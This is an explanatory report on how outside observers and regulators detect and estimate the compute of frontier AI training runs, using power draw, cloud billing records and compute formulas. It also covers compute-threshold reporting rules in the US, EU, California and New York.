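# Detecting and Measuring Frontier AI Training Runs from Outside

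## What an outside observer needs to find out about a training run

A training run is the computation that sets the parameters of an AI model, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does with an input. Training the largest models, usually called frontier models, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Some laws and proposed treaties attach duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26. Whether a duty applies therefore depends on a number that the developer knows but outsiders cannot look up. Existing rules rely on developers' own reports, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Anyone making such a check has to work from indirect evidence, such as buildings, electricity use, chip sales, rental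 records and the current in a cable.

The idea of checking AI development through its hardware took shape in 2023 and 2024. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in their memory, developers would keep a record of each run that could account for those copies, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. Shavit estimated that checking ten million chips worldwide for runs of around 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

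*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general argument that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to trace, while computing power, or "compute", is detectable and quantifiable. It is detectable because it takes large buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, and quantifiable because chips can be counted and have known speeds. The argument is strong for chips, but how far it applies to a training run depends on what the run physically does.

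### Training and inference

Training repeats one short cycle thousands or millions of times. In the forward pass, the chips feed a batch of examples through the model and measure how far its predictions are from the right answers. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to compute a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each parameter would change the error. Different groups of chips usually compute gradients for different parts of the batch, so they have to exchange and combine them over a fast network. A rule called the optimizer then turns the combined gradient into a small change to each parameter.

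The exchange requires the chips to stay synchronized. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power swings in data centres, describes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips computing in lockstep, and reports that a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80–95% within a fraction of a second when an iteration ends. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the typical rhythm at about one cycle a second, with high power during the forward and backward passes and low power during the exchange.

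Inference, the use of a finished model to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that inference has no backward pass or optimizer update. In the paper's recordings, the update makes training stand out most.

*The Cost of Context* (2026) describes two phases of language model inference. In prompt processing, or prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, and the speed of its arithmetic units limits how fast it can do so. In token generation, or decode, the model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters and stored context from memory. Prefill draws high power briefly, while decode draws less power for longer. A system with many users also adds and drops requests at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues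 model its power as a broad mix of frequencies with no regular cycle.

Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units about as busy as training does, so heavy use of those units is not in itself evidence of training. Some training also includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from the scores they receive, so a single run includes both kinds of work.

### Counting operations

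Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse in print with a rate in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP.

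A chip's peak rate is the most operations per second it can perform in a given number format. For the NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, Shavit takes about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Real workloads fall well short of the peak, since chips wait for memory and for each other. Utilisation is the share they achieve, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. The basic relation is then

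training compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

If 50,000 H100s run for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, they perform 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million, or roughly 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30% utilisation they would perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50%, 1.3 × 10^26.

The four factors are not equally hard for an outsider to get. The peak rate is public once the type of chip is known. The number of chips is a fact about a building or a contract. Utilisation and time are facts about what the chips were doing, and for these the observer needs either access or an assumption. Setting utilisation to 100% and time to the longest plausible period gives an upper limit, which may be far above the true figure. (A developer can skip the hardware altogether and count from the size of the model and its training data.)

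### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Detecting a training run" can mean establishing that a large facility exists, that it is training a model, or how many operations the run has used. Evidence that establishes one of these is often not enough to establish the next.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry updated in November 2026, estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about the chips. At 40% utilisation, that much computing capacity could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days if all of it were used for one run. But the capacity estimate would be the same if the chips spent those 36 days answering users' questions. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that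 finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it.

By contrast, Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment identified the type of work a chip was doing. With a probe around the power supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200, a close relative of the H100, they distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This was progress on a problem for which Shavit had seen no straightforward solution three years earlier. But their classifier uses features that do not depend on signal strength, so it cannot count operations. A probe on one chip also cannot show how many other chips belong to the same run.

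An observer may have to infer even the type of work from indirect evidence. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on a whole facility and state that it detects "a periodic schedule, not training itself". Other loads with a similar cycle also trigger it.

Records of chip use can show how much computing was done without showing what kind. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what companies that rent out chips could do for regulators, distinguishes "workload classification" (identifying the kind of work) from "compute accounting" (measuring the amount). The same chips over the same month might carry out one large training run, several small ones, or no training at all. A customer's total is still useful because no single run by that customer on those chips can exceed it.

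Electricity use alone is an unreliable guide to the number of operations in a training run. *HAWK* (2026), which measured a chip during both phases of inference, found that power did not closely track computational efficiency. Two jobs that use similar amounts of electricity can therefore perform very different numbers of operations, so an observer needs to know what the job was before converting energy into FLOP.

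Sastry and colleagues distinguish in a footnote between measuring the capacity of hardware and measuring the compute used to train a particular model. Compute is "quantifiable" mostly in the sense that hardware capacity is easy to count, but legal thresholds concern training compute.

### Three places to look from

A government with no access to a site has satellite images, company statements, trade data and whatever its intelligence services collect. It can find most large data centres, though Sastry and colleagues note that an operator might put one underground or inside another industrial building. They also note that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware rather than an AI supercomputer. The government can estimate a site's chips and power, and from those the maximum number of operations the site could perform. It cannot tell what the chips are computing unless a spy or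 a whistleblower describes it.

A cloud provider, a company that rents out chips in its own data centres, is in a much better position. Because it bills for chip use, it knows who the customer is, which chips they have and for how many hours. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter those records. Providers also commonly record power use and traffic between machines, but they do not normally see the customer's code or data.

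Even so, a frontier run has recognisable features at this level. According to the same study, one in 2024 was likely to involve tens of thousands of chips in fairly constant use, regular patterns of communication between them, and little traffic to the internet. The low internet traffic helps distinguish training from inference for customers. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that such inference needs constant internet traffic, while training typically reads data stored on site. A provider cannot see what the same customer rents elsewhere, and if a developer runs its own data centre, there is no outside provider for an observer to ask.

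An inspector on site can attach a meter that the operator does not control. Chips also report their own power, memory use and temperature, but software under the operator's control reads those figures, so the operator could forge them or replay old ones. How much the meter reveals depends heavily on where it is attached. A probe on one chip, like Gargiulo and Kulp's, takes ten million readings a second of a single workload. Kimpson and colleagues describe a meter at the input of a building, which might take about ten readings a second and measures the combined load of every job inside.

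A meter does not directly show what is being computed, wherever it is installed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes this point about tamper-detecting power meters, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model answering questions about sport, whose chip activity will look very similar to that of the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. This limitation is tolerable for a compute threshold, and even welcome to operators with secrets to protect. The practical obstacles are larger. An inspector needs permission to enter and probably has to monitor continuously, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the devices that would be useful for such a regime did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

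### What the operator is trying to do

How well an instrument works can depend on whether the operator cooperates. A cooperative operator declares its work and lets the inspector check the declaration, so the inspector can make a comparison instead of an open-ended search. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested such a comparison on one chip, using earlier recordings of the permitted work as the standard. When the recordings left out a permitted activity, the system raised false alarms about it.

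A careless operator neither reports its run nor disguises it, so the run should leave all the ordinary traces, but normal engineering sometimes removes them. For example, operators may smooth large swings in power because these can damage equipment and disturb the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports software that completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a very large cluster. An observer who relied on those pulses would have missed the run, even though no one was trying to hide it.

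The hardest case is an operator who wants to break a rule without getting caught. Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. A high detection rate on ordinary training is weak evidence that a monitor would catch such a party. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the building meter caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, but it missed runs using the most effective disguise in up to 73% of five-minute observations. With a full day of data, it caught at least 87% of those disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

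## What laws require developers and cloud companies to report

Governments usually find out about large training runs by asking the developer. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union, California and New York have each adopted a compute threshold, and in each case the developer, or the cloud company it rents from, determines whether the threshold applies. The rules differ considerably in what a regulator would learn. Some require notice that a run exists, and one also covers the capacity of a computing cluster. The two state laws do not appear to require a compute figure.

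### The US order of 2023 and the rules under it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that this threshold was lower because a model that specialises in biology may be dangerous with far less compute than a general one. Developers had to describe their current and planned training, the security around it, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

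The order separately required anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. This was probably the easiest part of the order for an outsider to check, because the duty did not depend on what the owner did with the chips. But two sites with 60,000 H100s each would have fallen outside the requirement, even if they were training one model together.

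The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of developer reports, began by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September, BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). On four fixed dates a year, a company would email BIS about any run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal kept the cluster trigger but dropped its reference to a single data centre and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

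After filing a notice, a company would have had to confirm for the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. A company that had never filed would not have had to confirm anything, so BIS could not have told from the lack of filings whether it had no large run or was hiding its first one.

The proposal did not state a penalty amount for false answers and described no audit of reported compute. BIS might still have been able to check the answers, because the Defense Production Act, the law it relied on, lets the government inspect company records and premises and take sworn testimony.

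The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a different rule for cloud companies in January 2024. A US provider would have to report within 15 days of learning that a deal with a foreign customer had led, or could lead, to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A deal that began below the technical limits would become reportable if changes during training pushed the model over them. The report would disclose that the run existed and give the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses. The proposal did not require providers to report the size of the run, though the department asked for comments on what else to require.

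The department planned to set the technical limits later. Until then, the order's own test for cloud reports required both a total above 10^26 operations and a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. The run of 50,000 H100s for 60 days in the previous section would have exceeded the total but fallen short of the peak, so the cloud company would not have had to report it.

This proposal had stronger enforcement provisions than the one for developers. A provider that failed to report a run it knew about, or should have known about, could face civil penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, and criminal penalties if it acted knowingly. The department could assess providers at its own discretion and request an audit of how they identified customers. Such an audit would check the provider's records of who its customers were but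 would not establish how many operations a customer had performed.

Neither rule appears to have taken effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on taking office in January 2025, and a further order told agencies to review their actions under it and suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* called the fate of both rules uncertain. In March 2025, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, still listed the cloud rule as not enacted. The cloud rule's customer-identification part also rests on the older Executive Order 13984, but the duty to report training runs came from the order that Trump revoked.

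Federal policy has since moved away from compute. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions may not be read to authorize mandatory licensing. The order does not require developers to report a training run, however large.

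### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a report with the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Developers do not have to publish the amount of compute, so readers learn at most that the company considers its model to be above the compute threshold. A company that considers its model to be below the threshold publishes no figure that anyone could dispute. The state may still learn of an unreleased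 model, because large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. A wrong compute figure would presumably violate the ban only if it bore on one of those subjects. The ban excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

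The legislature seems to have seen the difficulty. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026. The original bill required both that a model meet the 10^26 threshold and that its compute cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version uses California's definition of a covered model instead.

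New York has a filing requirement that California lacks. A large developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, for closely held firms, its owners, so the filings resemble a register of developers more than a register of training runs. The department might later ask for more, because the act gives it what Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad powers to make and enforce rules. The attorney general can also enforce parts of the act. When Governor Hochul announced the agreement on the amendments in December 2025, her office said the penalties,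 which cover false statements, would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, has the lowest general threshold of the group. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The total includes compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The cluster of 50,000 H100s that needs 60 days to perform 10^26 operations would pass 10^25 in six days.

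Article 52 of the act, as adopted, requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A developer usually learns that it will cross the threshold before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes the act's reasoning that training takes so much planning and advance allocation of compute that companies can tell whether they will cross it.

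The Commission can demand documents and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. Under the act's original timetable, the power to fine began on August 2, 2026. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, even without a truthful compute figure, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. This power is much more useful for a model on the market, which the Commission can test, than for one that a company has trained and kept to itself.

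### How far a regulator can rely on the reports

An honest developer can report its training compute more accurately than an outsider can estimate it, because the developer has logs. The outside estimate for the 50,000 H100s fell above or below the US threshold depending on the utilisation assumed. But the industry has no standard method for measuring and reporting compute, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, so two honest companies could file figures that are not comparable. The article also warns that companies may find "creative ways" to count compute if a lower total spares them stricter rules.

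A run that nobody declares does not appear in any of these systems. Comparing reports under the two Commerce proposals would have done little to expose one. Few runs would have produced two independent reports, because the developer rule applied to US persons and the cloud rule to foreign customers.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any authority has checked a reported compute figure against other evidence. BIS treats survey answers as confidential. California exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and employees' reports from its public records law, and the anonymised annual summaries that begin in January 2027 will cover incidents and employees' reports but not compute. A regulator and a company could dispute a missing notification for months without the public knowing, so the lack of a well-known case would not show that every developer has reported.

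The case for relying on self-reports anyway is that lying is risky for a large company. Few companies are above the thresholds, and all of them are well known. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developing GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million. Many people know about a project of that size, and it produces invoices and logs that an auditor with access could compare. SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations to the attorney general or a federal authority, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

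That protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster probably knows the size of a run better than anyone, but may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The fines are also small. SB 53's penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Damage to a company's standing with regulators and customers is probably the stronger deterrent, but it happens only if somebody discovers the violation.

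Self-reporting with audits and whistleblowers is a reasonable arrangement within one country, for companies that mostly intend to comply, but it is much weaker between rival states. A government that suspects another of running a secret project cannot subpoena the developer, protect a whistleblower in that country or rely on its courts to punish a false report. It would not normally see the reports either, because the confidentiality that makes companies willing to file them also applies to foreign governments.

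Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, discuss an international body that would track chips and check that developers use their compute as they say they do. They compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose history suggests that such a body could be slow to set up. Seven years passed between the first US proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the agency's statute took another four years to negotiate and bring into force. They also expect resistance from companies worried about exposing private data and from countries that see such controls as a way to protect American dominance. France's AI Commission had already made that complaint about Executive Order 14110.

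Bernabei and colleagues conclude that the main constraint is political, not technological. That looks too optimistic about the technology, since a year later *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found many of the necessary devices missing or untested.

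## How training compute is counted, and how errors matter near a threshold

Even a developer with complete logs has to estimate its training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that driver settings, compilers and chip instruction sets all affect the exact number of operations. One standard method calculates compute from the size of the model and its training data, and the other from the chips and how long they ran. The two usually agree to within a factor of two, which is accurate enough for tracking the growth of AI but not for deciding whether a model near a legal threshold is above or below it.

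### Counting from the model

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token of training text, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because each parameter takes part in two such calculations. One passes the error back to earlier layers of the model, and the other works out how that parameter should change. This adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6, so

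training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A text that the model reads twice counts twice.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a fuller count of 4.06 × 10^25. Most of the difference comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, but only about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula for models trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

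Mixture-of-experts models need a larger correction because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. N must therefore count only the active parameters, the ones a token passes through. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, counting all of them overstates its compute tenfold. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead*, DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese model of this kind, has 37 billion active parameters and had about 15 trillion tokens of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. With these figures, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

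### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak rate, utilisation and running time. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 H100s. An outsider who knew only this would have to assume typical values for time and utilisation. Erben and colleagues put these at two to four months for a leading model and 20–60%. Assuming 90 days and 40% gives 5.1 × 10^25 operations, about a third more than the count from the model. The low end of both ranges gives 1.7 × 10^25, and the high end of both gives 1.0 × 10^26, which is the American threshold. At 40% utilisation, the two methods would agree if the chips had run for 67 days.

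The two methods give closer estimates when developers publish the missing details. For 23 models in Epoch AI's database with enough information to use both, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

Utilisation is probably not the largest source of error for conventional pre-training. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares utilisation figures from large runs over six years and finds that they vary by less than a factor of two. The number format can matter as much. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an observer who wrongly assumes 16-bit training will estimate about half the true compute. Epoch AI notes that for MedBERT, a small medical model trained on one chip for a week, the unreported arithmetic settings alone could change the estimate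 by a factor of four.

Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it can, which avoids guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the chip method for regulation because it works for any training technique and doesn't require a company to reveal its model's design. They propose that developers report both figures so that a regulator can compare them, but suggest treating a mismatch as evidence of a breach only when it exceeds a factor of ten. A company that halved both figures would pass this check, and they accept that comparing a company's own numbers cannot expose fraud.

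### Estimating models whose developers publish little

Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods and compute. For the others, outsiders rely heavily on Epoch AI. The group's public database covered more than 3,700 models in November 2026, according to its *AI scaling*.

When neither formula is usable, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off the compute that matches the scores of the model with undisclosed compute, and checks the method by holding back some of the scores. Epoch AI used this approach for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer with better training methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so the method overestimates its model's compute.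 Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but a secretive developer's efficiency is hard to know.

In other cases the best evidence is about the data centre. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and a run of 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles). At 40% utilisation, the two low ends give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the two high ends give 5.7 × 10^26, both above the US threshold. But in an analysis of research spending, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of only 15–35% for pre-training. At 15%, the low ends give 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

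Epoch AI grades its training compute figures by how wrong they could be. Its 90% intervals extend a factor of 3 in each direction for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. The "confident" grade includes figures that developers published themselves, so many of those are probably accurate to much better than a factor of 3. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from second-hand reports of its hardware and training time, and grades that figure "speculative". A speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an interval from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

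Nobody seems to have tested these intervals on the models that matter most. A test would require a developer to publish the true figure for a model after outsiders had estimated it, and there appears to be no well-documented case of this. The comparison of 23 models is the nearest substitute, but it covers developers who were unusually open.

### Which operations count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest official account of what to include in the total. They do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The following division is based on the guidelines' examples. In it, synthetic data means training data that a model produced, and distillation means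 training one model to imitate another, its "parent".

| Compute spent on | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into this one | Yes |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
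| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. But if the synthetic data effort fails and the developer discards all the results, it doesn't have to count any of that compute. Compute for an abandoned training run also appears not to count, unless the developer starts its next model from that run's parameters.

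The legal total is hard to infer from chip use because a company's chips also run its experiments and failed runs, so a count of everything they did will be too high. The gap can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates compute for the final run alone. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

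By contrast, a distilled model's total excludes the compute used to train its parent, even though much of its ability may come from the parent. Suppose a company trains a parent with 2 × 10^26 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 to train a smaller model on the parent's private outputs. The smaller model's total is 3 × 10^25 plus the operations used to generate those outputs. The 2 × 10^26 operations count only toward the parent's total.

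Erben and colleagues would count some compute differently. They would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. If a developer built a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 operations, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25, while the Commission's rule adds all ten, for a total of 10^26. They admit that their version could let a developer hide compute.

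They would also excuse developers from tracking minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total, because the two estimation methods disagree by about that much once averaged. Thresholds are set a factor of ten apart, they argue, so mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 operations for one of 4 × 10^25 hardly matters. This is reasonable for a model far above the 10^25 threshold, but a developer that tracked 8.5 × 10^24 operations and left out 20% of the total would have used 1.06 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption.

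### Reinforcement learning

When a model generates answers during reinforcement learning, the chips do the same work as when it serves customers, but this work is part of training and should count as training compute. Erben and colleagues count any computation that produces training material from the model's current state, and the Commission's rule on non-public synthetic data seems to lead to the same result.

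AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used far more compute to choose moves than to learn from them. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from it took about 10^11, less than 0.2% of the total. A monitor that looked only for backward passes would therefore have missed almost all of the computation.

Language models are less extreme. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so if the model learns from everything it generates, generation is a quarter of the operations. Its share of the time is larger because chips generate text inefficiently. If their utilisation during generation is a third of what it is during learning, generation and learning each take half the time. If the model also learns from only one answer in four, generation takes 80% of the time and 57%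 of the operations.

Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning as a whole. If an observer knew the chips used and the running time, but assumed a typical pre-training utilisation of 40% for a stage that achieved 10%, they would overestimate its compute by a factor of four.

The share of training that takes this form is poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. For DeepSeek-R1, Erben and colleagues (2025) give a split of roughly 80% pre-training and 20% later training for reasoning, but they warn against generalising from this one model. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the software company Cursor disclosed in 2026 that reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 had used more compute than pre-training the model it started from.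 Digital Applied concludes that this has become normal at leading companies, but one specialised coding model is weak evidence for that. Other kinds of later training still use very little compute. The preference training of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model built on Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

If the industry follows Composer 1.5, the usual estimates, which apply 6 × N × D to the pre-training text, will become less reliable, as will monitors that recognise only pre-training. Both would miss more than half of such a model's compute.

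### The EU's margin of error

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may use any estimation method, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It must document its assumptions and, if the model is above the threshold, give the Commission the figure to two significant digits and explain how it calculated it. All operations count equally whatever the number format, so training in 8-bit arithmetic saves time but does not lower the total.

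Two standard methods of estimating training compute differ by 40% on average when applied to the same model, so the margin between an estimate and a threshold is less secure than it looks. A developer can make a more accurate estimate because it knows its hardware utilisation and the model's number of active parameters, but an outsider usually cannot.

The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 8.0 × 10^24 operations may really have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Read literally, the wording might even let a developer that expects to use 1.2 × 10^25 report 9.3 × 10^24, because the higher figure is within 30% of the lower one. The Commission presumably does not intend this, since it expects a notification when a developer can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold. The margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25.

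Developers have to estimate training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they still have to monitor the total throughout the model's life, including later fine-tuning. A model that finishes pre-training at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold if the developer then adds 10% more compute.

### An estimate just below the line

Suppose an outsider estimates a run at 0.8 × 10^26 operations and the threshold is 10^26. Errors in such estimates tend to multiply because each uncertain input scales the result. It is therefore natural to assume a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2, the true figure has about a two-in-three chance of being between half the estimate and twice the estimate.

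The threshold is 1.25 times the estimate. To find how many standard deviations away that is, divide the logarithm of 1.25 by the logarithm of the error factor. For a factor of 1.3 the answer is 0.85, and about 20% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. For a factor of 2 it is 0.32, and about 37% lies beyond. The same calculation gives the chance that the true figure exceeds 10^26 in other cases:

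| Estimate | Error factor 1.3 | Error factor 2 | Error factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 × 10^26 | under 0.1% | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 × 10^26 | 0.4% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.8 × 10^26 | 20% | 37% | 44% |

Uncertainty of a factor of 2 corresponds roughly to Epoch AI's "confident" grade, and a factor of 4 to its "likely" grade. If a "likely" estimate is 0.8 × 10^26, the chance that the run exceeded a 10^26 threshold is close to even.

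These figures assume that the observer initially had no reason to expect one size of run more than another, but smaller runs are more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be about 165 released models above 10^25 operations and about 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) above 10^26. If sizes in between follow the same pattern, the 37% falls to about 30% and the 20% to about 18%. Developers who deliberately stay under the threshold would lower the chance further.

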